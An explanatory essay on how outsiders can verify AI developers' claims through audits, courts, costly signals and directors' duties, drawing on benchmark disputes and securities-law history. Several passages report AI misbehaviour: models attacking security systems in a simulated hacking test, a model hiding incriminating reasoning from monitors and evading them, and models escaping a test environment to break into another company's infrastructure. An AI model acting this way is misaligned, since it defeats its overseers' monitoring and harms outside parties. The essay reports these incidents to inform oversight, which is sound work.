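# Verifiable claims about AI systems: how audits, courts and directors' duties test what developers say

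## Why a company's own word proves little, and what lets others check it

A claim about an AI system is verifiable if it is precise enough that evidence could show it to be false, and if people other than the speaker can obtain that evidence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in roughly this sense. AI developers, the companies that build AI models, make many claims about their systems and their own conduct, such as that a model refuses dangerous requests or that the company will halt work if tests reveal a certain risk. Customers, investors and governments rely on these claims but can seldom confirm them. People the developer does not control can provide two broad kinds of check. Auditors or other evaluators can inspect before harm occurs, and a developer can face legal consequences after saying something false. The 2020 paper draws a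 comparison with air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around an aircraft manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety.

### A safety statement

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported in a post, *Path to Astra* (2026), that its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. At that level a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also said it believed "Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under its Preparedness Framework, a published safety document that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. The company released the model two days later, with a summary of the safety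 work in its *Safety overview* (2026).

How much a reader learns from the quoted words depends on how likely OpenAI would have been to write them if the safeguards were poor. OpenAI wrote the framework, set the threshold, ran most of the tests it reports and judged the results, and it earns money from the release. The post gives no number for "sufficiently", but other parts of it are more exact. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers set traps in a simulated hacking exercise to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Someone with the same tests and models could find out if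 these figures were wrong. Whether the figures justify the word "sufficiently" is OpenAI's own judgement. Such loose wording is common. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers' thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition.

Following the wording closely does not help much either. Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary first rated the alignment risk, roughly the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "low". On 25 June the company corrected this to "very low" to match a later section of the card. Later in the year, in the card for the successor models, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing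 greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. From the summary alone, a reader could not have told whether "low" was an error or a deliberate judgement.

### What developers know and others do not

Someone reading a developer's claims faces an information asymmetry, meaning that the developer knows things that matter to the reader but that the reader cannot see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks for policymakers, lists some of them: which data developers used for training, what safety problems arose during development, and how a model performed on internal tests. Developers keep much of this private. They have some good reasons, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data, and an outsider cannot tell which reason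 applies. Most outsiders also cannot build a similar model to study, since a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

It is even harder to learn about models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem for regulators. A regulator needs facts about a system's training, capabilities and uses to establish that the law covers it, but has no authority to demand those facts until it has done so.

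Developers also lack some of the relevant knowledge. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A company can therefore make a false safety claim in good faith, and penalties for lying do not supply the knowledge it lacks.

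The simplest remedy for an information gap is for developers to publish more, and it does some good. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that disclosure lets outsiders track jumps in capability, notice where a company breaks its own rules, and spot weaknesses its staff have missed. Some disclosures are also believable because they are awkward for the company, which has little reason to invent them. On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the model was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to.

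But publication has limits, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An exact description of a safeguard helps people who want to break it, and developers already withhold their analyses of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Records of real use would show how a system behaves outside the laboratory, but they contain users' private conversations.

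Much of the evidence also takes an expert to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was wary of this result, which a lay reader might have accepted, because the test material might have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. It therefore built another version of the test from 20 flaws that had come to light more recently. A good score can also hide a bad system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Comparing published scores would not have revealed this, because the tuned models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more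 reliable models.

### What a statement is worth, in numbers

A developer's statement that its AI system is safe is weak evidence if developers of unsafe systems can say the same without penalty. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 of every 100 systems are safe. Every developer of a safe system calls it safe, and 90% of the developers of unsafe systems call theirs safe too. Developers would then call 97 systems safe, of which 70 are safe and 27 are not. Hearing the claim should therefore raise a reader's confidence that a given system is safe only from 70% to 70/97, or about 72%.

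Suppose the reader learns the result of a test that safe systems pass 95% of the time and unsafe systems pass 10% of the time. Out of 100 systems, 66.5 safe ones and 3 unsafe ones pass on average. A pass raises confidence that a system is safe from 70% to 66.5/69.5, or about 96%, and a failure lowers it to about 11%.

The general rule behind both results is Bayes' rule, which in this case takes the form:

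odds of safety afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of safe systems that produce the evidence ÷ share of unsafe systems that produce it)

The ratio in brackets is 100/90, or about 1.1, for the developer's statement and 95/10, or 9.5, for a pass on the test. If developers of safe and unsafe systems make a statement equally often, its ratio is exactly 1, and it should not change anyone's view of whether a system is safe, even when a particular developer is telling the truth.

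The test loses value if the developer can choose which results to publish. If the developer of an unsafe system can run the test ten times and publish a single pass, the chance of having a pass to publish is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming the runs are independent. A safe system will almost always have one too, so a published pass raises confidence that the system is safe to only about 78%. Readers of public material are often in this position. Brundage and colleagues observe in the 2026 paper that such material rarely lets readers judge whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. This is why it matters that evaluators are independent of the company they test.

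A developer's statement can become stronger evidence, even if nobody tests it, when developers of unsafe systems have a reason to stop making it. In the example, a credible threat of penalties might cut the share of those developers who say "safe" from 90% to 20%. Only 6 unsafe systems would then be called safe, along with the 70 that are, so the statement alone would justify about 92% confidence that a system is safe.

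Scholars of international relations have long studied this problem, because governments also have to make promises and threats that others have reason to doubt. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the problem that people cannot credibly convey private information when others know they have a motive to misstate it. In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied this literature to AI, defining costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to make good on them. In the terms of that literature, a company that publicly commits to testing its models is "tying its hands", because breaking the commitment will embarrass it. Other signals cost money at the outset, like building test facilities, or over time, like sustained verification. Some initial costs can be recovered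 later, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret. A signal separates safe developers from unsafe ones only if it is more costly for the unsafe ones. An observer learns very little from an expensive laboratory that both can afford and would build for other reasons.

When any developer can call its system safe, whether or not it is, careful developers are at a disadvantage. They pay for safety work, while, as Brundage and colleagues note, less cautious competitors can make similar claims at lower expense. Economists call the result adverse selection: buyers cannot see quality and will not pay extra for it, so the market favours developers who skimp. If this reduced the share of safe systems in the example from 70% to 50%, the developer's claim that its system is safe would justify only about 53% confidence.

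### When a false claim does not pay

How large the price must be follows from a simple condition. A developer that weighs only expected money has no reason to make a false claim if:

chance of exposure × penalty > gain from the claim

Suppose a false claim brings in $10 million and has a 20% chance of being exposed. For the claim to lose money on average, the penalty, which includes lost customers as well as fines and damages, must exceed $10 million ÷ 0.2, or $50 million. That threshold rises to $200 million if the chance of exposure falls to 5%, and drops to $12.5 million if the chance rises to 80%. Exposure here requires somebody to find the falsehood, prove it and get the company penalized, so suspicion alone is not enough.

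The condition is hard to meet. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, so a penalty larger than that adds no deterrence, which is a serious gap when the possible harm is catastrophic. Managers who need to sell a product this quarter give less weight to a judgment that arrives six years later. The gain may also be far above $10 million because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

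Outsiders can change two of these quantities. Inspection mostly affects the chance of exposure, and the law mostly affects the penalty. If a company gains $10 million by lying and faces a 20% chance of exposure and a $40 million penalty, its expected loss is $8 million, so lying is still profitable. Inspections that raised the chance of exposure to 30% would raise the expected loss to $12 million, making lying unprofitable without any change in the law.

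### Inspection beforehand

Inspection can find a fault while there is still time to fix it, before anyone is hurt. Government inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. AI has moved in this direction only recently. Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface, much as a customer would, which tells them little about how the developer runs its systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which independent evaluators, usually working in the company's offices, have access comparable to employees' to internal systems, staff and documents.

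There have been two early attempts. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and broken into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and because of the incident's scale they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

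That commitment is another claim by a developer, and it points to the weakness of voluntary inspection. The company decides who comes in, for how long, and what they see, and it may also have a say in what the public hears. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of disclosure, from none, to a bare statement that a review took place, to a summary, to a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Developers would keep a narrow contractual right to remove sensitive information before publication, while the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any removal affected the conclusions. Without terms like these, outsiders may learn nothing from even a thorough inspection.

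### Legal consequences afterwards

Unlike a voluntary inspector, a court can compel a company to disclose evidence. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath during a stage called discovery. Federal courts weigh how relevant a request is and whether the burden of meeting it is proportionate, but a company cannot refuse merely because the documents are embarrassing. Witnesses also have a strong reason to tell the truth, because knowingly lying under oath about something material is perjury, which is a crime.

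To reach that stage, a claimant needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Someone who read a false safety statement but lost nothing by it usually lacks standing. The statement must also be one that a court will treat as a statement of fact. Courts generally give no remedy for puffery, which is praise too vague to meet that test. OpenAI's description of Astra as "our most aligned model to date" is closer to puffery than the model's 91.5% refusal rate is. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant also bears the burden of proof, so they must produce evidence and persuade the court that the claim is more likely true than not.

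Another check comes from the fiduciary duty that directors owe their company, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for its benefit. A board may therefore have to answer for its conduct even if no customer relied on a false statement. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020 that an AI company could make a promise to share AI's benefits credible by making a legally binding commitment that changes these duties.

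Claimants in court still know less about an AI system than its developer does. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a Catch-22 in which a claimant must justify a request for access to a system but often can do so only with information from inside it. The paper surveys 24 US proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that prosecutors use to interpret DNA samples. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In one of these, a 2015 California case, the court cited published studies of the program's reliability, although the developer had produced much of that evidence himself and had a financial interest in the program.

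Even a successful request may take a lot of work and produce no public answer. In the copyright suit that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI set up two computers on which the newspapers' lawyers could search its training data. The *Times* had spent more than 150 hours searching when results stored on one of the machines disappeared, and the two sides disagree about who was to blame. Cen and colleagues find that parties have often settled after court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws. A settlement may compensate the claimant, but it ends the dispute without a court deciding whether the company's claims were true.

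Lawsuits also normally come after the harm, and AI harms can be hard to trace to one design decision when a developer, an application builder and a user have each played a part. An earlier inspection can help by leaving a record of what the company knew and did. One check can also open the way to another, as happened in the TrueAllele cases. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court did grant access to the source code, after the defence had pointed to FST, a similar program. A federal judge had ordered the release of FST's code in a previous case, and people who examined it found that the program left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA. The documentation had not mentioned this choice, which later analysis showed could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey defendant could therefore cite a specific hidden flaw in a comparable system, evidence that a claimant in a Catch-22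 normally lacks.

Developers can benefit too. Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit lets a company that adopts an AI system show before any accident that it took reasonable care, instead of having to argue this afterwards. Courts can also strengthen inspection, because they can order a company to produce documents that an invited evaluator can only request.

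## The 2020 report on verifiable claims, and how many claims can be checked now

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, where 35 people from universities, AI companies and civil society groups discussed trust in AI development. The writers later narrowed the subject to the claims that developers make, partly in response to outside reviewers. Miles Brundage and colleagues published the report in April 2020. Its 59 authors included staff of Google and of OpenAI, where Brundage then worked, so employees of AI developers helped write a list of things that outsiders could demand of those companies.

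By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles. These were not binding, and outsiders had few ways to tell whether a company followed them. The report called on developers to go further and make "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. This is a looser standard than formal verification in computer science, which seeks a mathematical proof that a system has some property. Among the report's examples of what developers say, a promise to follow a written protocol for handling data can meet the standard, but a promise to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests" cannot until someone specifies what would break it.

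Brundage and colleagues give three reasons for wanting verifiable claims. First, people affected by AI deserve to be able to scrutinize what developers tell them. Second, users and governments can set higher standards if they can see who meets them. Third, developers that cannot tell whether their rivals are being careful may cut corners for fear of falling behind. Arms control treaties face a similar problem, because a state that cannot see what others are building may assume they are cheating and start cheating itself.

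### The ten recommendations

The report groups its recommendations by the part of AI development they concern.

| Area | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A coalition of interested parties should set up a task force on how to conduct and fund audits by outsiders. |
| Institutions | Developers should run red-team exercises, in which people attack a system as an adversary would, and share their methods. |
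| Institutions | Developers should try out bounties, which are rewards for people who find and report bias or safety flaws. |
| Institutions | Developers should share more information about AI incidents. |
| Software | Standards bodies should work with academia and industry on audit trails, the records that safety-critical AI systems must keep. |
| Software | Developers and funders should support research into interpretability, the study of how AI systems produce their outputs, with a focus on auditing and risk assessment. |
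| Software | Developers should build, share and use tools for machine learning that protect private data. |
| Hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips. |
| Hardware | At least one developer should measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail. |
| Hardware | Governments should buy much more computing power for academics, so that they can check industry's claims. |

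Some of these measures would work best together. An auditor who knows how much computing power a company owns, and how much of it went to declared projects, can ask how the rest was used. Secure chips could let a customer confirm that a cloud provider is running the model it advertises. Researchers have since pursued this idea with cryptography.

None of the ten recommendations concerns company law, but the report briefly covers it in a survey of other mechanisms, because an organisation's incentives are evidence of how it will behave. A company might become a benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose, or adopt the binding change to directors' fiduciary duties already mentioned. The report also cites the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. It does not say who could sue if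 directors ignored their changed fiduciary duties, and directors have little reason to follow a duty that nobody has standing to enforce.

The report also acknowledges that verifiable claims would not be enough to make developers behave responsibly. The public usually cares more about broad properties, such as safety in general, but narrow ones, such as a score on one safety test, are much easier to verify. Even where people could check a claim, they may not bother, just as consumers who value privacy often choose a convenient product that compromises it. When someone shows that a claim is false, the people it harmed may lack the power to get anything changed. The report concludes that regulation will be needed to make developers provide evidence for their important claims.

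### Claims, Arguments and Evidence

To connect narrow evidence to a broad claim, the report borrows a method from safety engineering called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence use it to build an assurance case, which is a documented justification for a claim such as "this power station is safe". In some industries a regulator will not issue a safety certificate until the case persuades it. The method can be set out in five steps:

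1. State the main claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
2. Break it into subclaims that together would establish it. For a power station, one might be that cooling continues if the main electricity supply fails.
3. Collect evidence for each subclaim, from the design, the development process, past experience, tests or formal analysis. Here it might be records of tests on the backup pumps.
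4. Write down the argument that leads from the evidence to the subclaim, such as the reasons for thinking that the tests resembled a real power failure.
5. Label as an assumption anything that has no justification, and let independent reviewers challenge the whole case.

The fourth step is the easiest to skip, because good evidence can seem to need no explanation. An argument often relies on what engineers call substitution, which means using evidence about one thing to support a claim about another that is supposed to be equivalent. Test records for one pump are weak evidence about a different model. Researchers at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) offer policymakers a similar routine for claims based on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. They suggest asking what someone is claiming, what the benchmark tested, and what evidence connects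 the two.

### The dispute over o3's mathematics score

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult unpublished problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later Epoch AI published its own results, in which o3 scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

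| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Model | Preview of o3 | o3 as released |
| Computing budget | "Aggressive", with no figure given | Epoch AI's own settings |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |

A customer who heard the December announcement might have concluded that the version of o3 they could soon use would solve a quarter of such problems. That conclusion depends on several subclaims: that OpenAI tested the same model it later sold, that customers would get similar computing power, that the problems were a fair test, and that the model had not learned the answers beforehand.

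OpenAI did not test the model it went on to sell. It told ARC Prize, which runs a separate benchmark of abstract puzzles, that the public o3 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize had tested the preview itself and recorded scores of 76% with a low computing budget and 88% with a high one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the released model scored 41% on a low setting and 53% on a medium one. Because an outsider found a large gap between the two models on another test, OpenAI's higher FrontierMath score is more plausible, though still unconfirmed.

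The computing budget also differed. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, for example to reason for longer or make several attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also names a stronger scaffold as a possible cause of the gap. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

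The change in the problem set probably cannot explain the whole gap. If the 290 problems included all of the earlier 180, a model that solved 45 of the 180 (25%) would score at least 45/290 (about 16%) on the larger set, even if it failed every added problem. On that assumption, some of the fall to 10% must have come from the model, the computing budget or the scaffold.

OpenAI had paid for the test, which raised the question of whether o3 could have learned the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the solutions to all of them except a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was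 paying. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but said "Epoch can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the reserved problems.

None of this shows that OpenAI's statement was false. Its December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's later one, according to a news report carried by BusinessGhana, and Chen had mentioned the heavy use of computing power. But Epoch took no part in OpenAI's tests and examined a different model, so its April result did not test the 25% figure. It did refute the customer's conclusion about the product.

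### How outsiders check mathematics scores now

The o3 figures are now out of date. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on FrontierMath's three lower tiers of difficulty and 88% on the hardest. Those scores came from a version of the benchmark corrected after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. The corrections raised scores across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar. OpenAI and Epoch had therefore both measured o3 with a faulty test, and an outsider who repeated either test exactly would have reproduced the errors.

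Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the full prompt, the code and the computing limits as well as a headline score. A model can use up to a million tokens, the small pieces of text that it processes, and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. Epoch raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because more and more models were running out, so even when the problems stay the same, a score means little unless the reader knows the limits. Most of the problems are private, which helps keep the answers out of training data but stops the public from repeating the full test. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

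Other tests don't need a secret answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had resolved as of August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. All the systems use the same published software and have a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other systems solved none. These low scores are for systems working alone on $300 per problem, and AI has solved famous open problems in projects with other budgets and methods.

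A fixed list also guards against selective publication, because readers can count both successes and failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". The list does not show how much of a solution came from earlier work that the model had read.

When a proof is written for people instead of a computer, experts have to read it. In October 2026 the project First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours each to solve ten research problems without human help. Thirty experts then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. First Proof published these costs, so outsiders can see the effect of extra computing and a better scaffold, which they had to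 guess at in the o3 dispute. It also published the solutions, source code, system logs and reviewers' reports.

Funding can also come with fewer conditions. Epoch AI charges for access to the programs that check solutions to the open problems in *FrontierMath*. It has committed to offering that access uniformly and never exclusively to one organisation, so a company that pays gains no private advantage over its rivals.

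### Two counts of developers' claims

Most claims about AI systems have no proof checker or panel of referees to test them. In two 2026 studies, researchers tried to measure how many such claims can be checked or are well supported.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could validate a claim using only the information published with it. The study covered 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, and graded each claim on six fields relevant to reproducing the result. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The most common failings were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and a lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat it.

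Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. The paper graded them on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that publishes principles for AI.

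| Grade | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

The two headline figures, 21% and 38%, are probably not two estimates of the same quantity, because chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If Chaudhury's 61 claims were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would run from about 13% to 33%, which does not quite overlap with Mahule's range of 33.5% to 42.8%. Both ranges are also too narrow to describe developers' claims in general, because neither study clearly drew its claims at random, and several claims from one document are likely to share its faults.

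The studies also measured different things. Chaudhury's rubric covers whether an outsider could check a claim, while Mahule's grades cover how well a claim is supported. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results, treats these separately, noting that a result can be fully reproducible but poorly documented for a reader who wants to know what it means.

Whether outsiders can repeat a test is separate from how well its result supports a safety claim. A developer could publish every prompt and scoring rule behind a 94% refusal rate, so that anyone with the model could repeat the test. The result would still be weak support for calling the model safe, since a determined attacker may try requests that the test left out. A developer could also describe in detail how outside experts tried to get help with biological weapons from a model, and what happened. That description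 might support a safety claim well, but outsiders could not repeat the test if the prompts were too dangerous to publish.

So the 21% are not necessarily a subset of the 38.1%. Even if both percentages applied to the same claims, the share that was both verifiable and well supported could be anywhere from zero to 21%. Grading the same claims with both rubrics would show how closely the rubrics agree. The samples also differ. Mahule's total includes HELM's reports, which come from outside evaluators, so it does not purely measure what developers say about their own models. Including those reports may have raised the total.

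The studies all find that many published claims give readers too little information to check them. Each study covers a single point in time, so they cannot show whether matters have improved since 2020. Some evidence suggests they have worsened. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, was only 40 out of 100 in 2025, and the weighted average for leading developers had fallen by nine points in a year. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a proposal to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

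### Why safety claims do worst

The low support for safety claims in Mahule's study fits the 2020 report's warning that broad claims are harder to verify than narrow ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which outsiders tend to get less evidence for a claim the more it matters, which they call an "evidential inversion". For an ordinary image-recognition result, researchers often publish the code, the model and a fixed set of test images. But for a claim that experts found a model gave no dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons, the public may get only a prose summary, without the test procedure or the reason for the threshold.

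A safety claim also combines a measurement with a judgement. OpenAI, for example, wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. To check such a claim, an outsider needs the data, how much risk the developer considered acceptable, and why it thought the tests resembled real use.

Developers could fix some of the failings Chaudhury found by writing more carefully, for instance by naming the exact model version and describing the whole test. Some evidence, however, is too dangerous to release. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies evaluated the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure they could observe at the time. Even so, Anthropic had redacted important parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the tests behind its safety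 claims.

Under their proposal, the strength of a claim would depend on how much access others have to its evidence. If publication is safe, authors would release everything needed to repeat the test. If it is not, they would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary. Some of the 2020 report's authors made a similar proposal in 2026, to give auditors private access to developers' evidence. Both of the 2026 counts might miss such a check, since they graded public documents. If even confidential review is impossible, authors could still mention the test as background, but could not use it to argue that a model falls below a danger threshold or is fit for release.

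## Company accounts: how audits and liability made them credible

In finance, approved auditors already routinely study confidential records and publish a conclusion. A listed company prepares its own accounts from invoices, contracts and bank records that the public does not see, and it has a reason to overstate its results, because good results raise its share price. Investors still rely on those accounts when they buy shares. In the United States, federal law requires companies to publish accounts in a standard form and have an outside auditor examine the records, and it allows lawsuits against the people responsible for false figures. Since 2002, it has also required chief executives to certify the accounts personally and auditors to undergo inspection.

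### Compulsory disclosure and the price of a false statement

About half of the $50 billion of new securities offered to Americans in the decade after the First World War proved worthless, according to a congressional report cited in *Liability Under Registration Statements, § 11*, a chapter of a legal handbook. Congress responded with two laws. The Securities Act of 1933 normally requires a company to file a registration statement, which describes its business and includes its accounts, before selling new shares or bonds to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies with publicly traded shares to keep reporting afterwards, now every quarter and every year.

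Section 11 of the 1933 Act, listed in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets buyers sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or an omission that makes it misleading. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Buyers can sue the company, everyone who signed the statement, every director, the banks that underwrote the sale, and any accountant who agreed to be named as having certified part of it.

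The company is liable even for an honest mistake. The other defendants can escape liability by proving that they made a reasonable investigation and had good grounds to believe the document's statements. Directors and banks face an easier test for figures that an auditor has certified. They need only show that they did not believe the figures were false and had no reasonable ground to believe so. The auditor gets no such relief for its own work, so the heaviest duty to investigate the accounts falls on an outsider who has seen the books.

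Suppose an investor pays $20 for a share in a new offering and still holds it when she sues, by which time it is worth $8. She can claim $12. If the defendants prove that something other than the false statement, such as a market-wide drop, caused $5 of the fall, she gets $7. She must sue within a year of when she discovered the falsehood, or should have, and no more than three years after the offering. The Act voids any contract term that waives her rights.

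False statements in later reports usually come under Rule 10b-5, a fraud rule under the 1934 Act. The rule is harder to use, and the law firm Bracewell sets out the main differences in *Section 11 in Review* (2024).

| What the investor must prove | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| That the defendant knew of the falsehood or was reckless | No | Yes |
| That the investor relied on the statement | Usually not | Yes, though courts often presume it for widely traded shares |
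| That the falsehood caused the loss | No, but defendants can reduce damages by proving other causes | Yes |

Outsiders can rarely prove what a company's managers knew, so removing the need to prove it makes an exposed falsehood much more likely to cost money. Both rules also cover material claims other than accounting figures, and US regulators have used securities law against companies that misled investors about their AI.

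### The auditor, the signature and the inspector

Liability is of little use if nobody discovers the falsehood. Shareholders cannot go through a company's books themselves, so an outside accounting firm audits them. Its staff compare a sample of transactions with contracts, bank statements and confirmations from customers, and examine the estimates behind figures such as expected bad debts. The firm gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US accounting rules. Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee.

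Before the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, chief executives of companies caught in fraud had typically denied all knowledge and blamed their subordinates. The Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer each to personally sign a certification in every quarterly and annual report. They must certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the figures give a fair picture. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

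The same Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises it. Annual fees on public companies fund the board, according to a guide to the Act by the software company SailPoint, so it does not need the firms it inspects to hire it. PCAOB staff inspect the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. They select some of each firm's audits and review the files. Their most serious finding, known as a Part I.A deficiency, is that a firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it. By law the board must publish a report on each inspection, though parts of it stay confidential.

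### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Congress added certification and inspection after the older safeguards failed at Enron, an energy trader that was the seventh-largest company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had filed annual reports signed by its directors, and Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, had audited its accounts.

Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2002), in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, found that about $25 million of this was for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Some of the advice concerned transactions that Andersen's own auditors had to judge. The firm billed $5.7 million, on top of its regular audit fees, for advice on deals with the LJM partnerships and an entity called Chewco.

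Enron also used deals called the Raptors to conceal losses on its investments. It set up entities that promised to cover any such losses, so that it could keep them out of its reported profits. An LJM partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, put $30 million into each Raptor on the understanding that it would get about $40 million back within six months. Most of what backed the Raptors' promises was Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. If its share price fell along with the investments, the insurance would be worthless.

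In the autumn of 2001 Andersen, Enron's auditor, concluded that the accounting method used for the Raptors broke GAAP, although Andersen itself had advocated the method. The correction reduced Enron's shareholders' equity (what a company owns minus what it owes) by $1.2 billion. Enron also had to bring Chewco onto its books, at a loss of $500 million, because of accounting errors made years before, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

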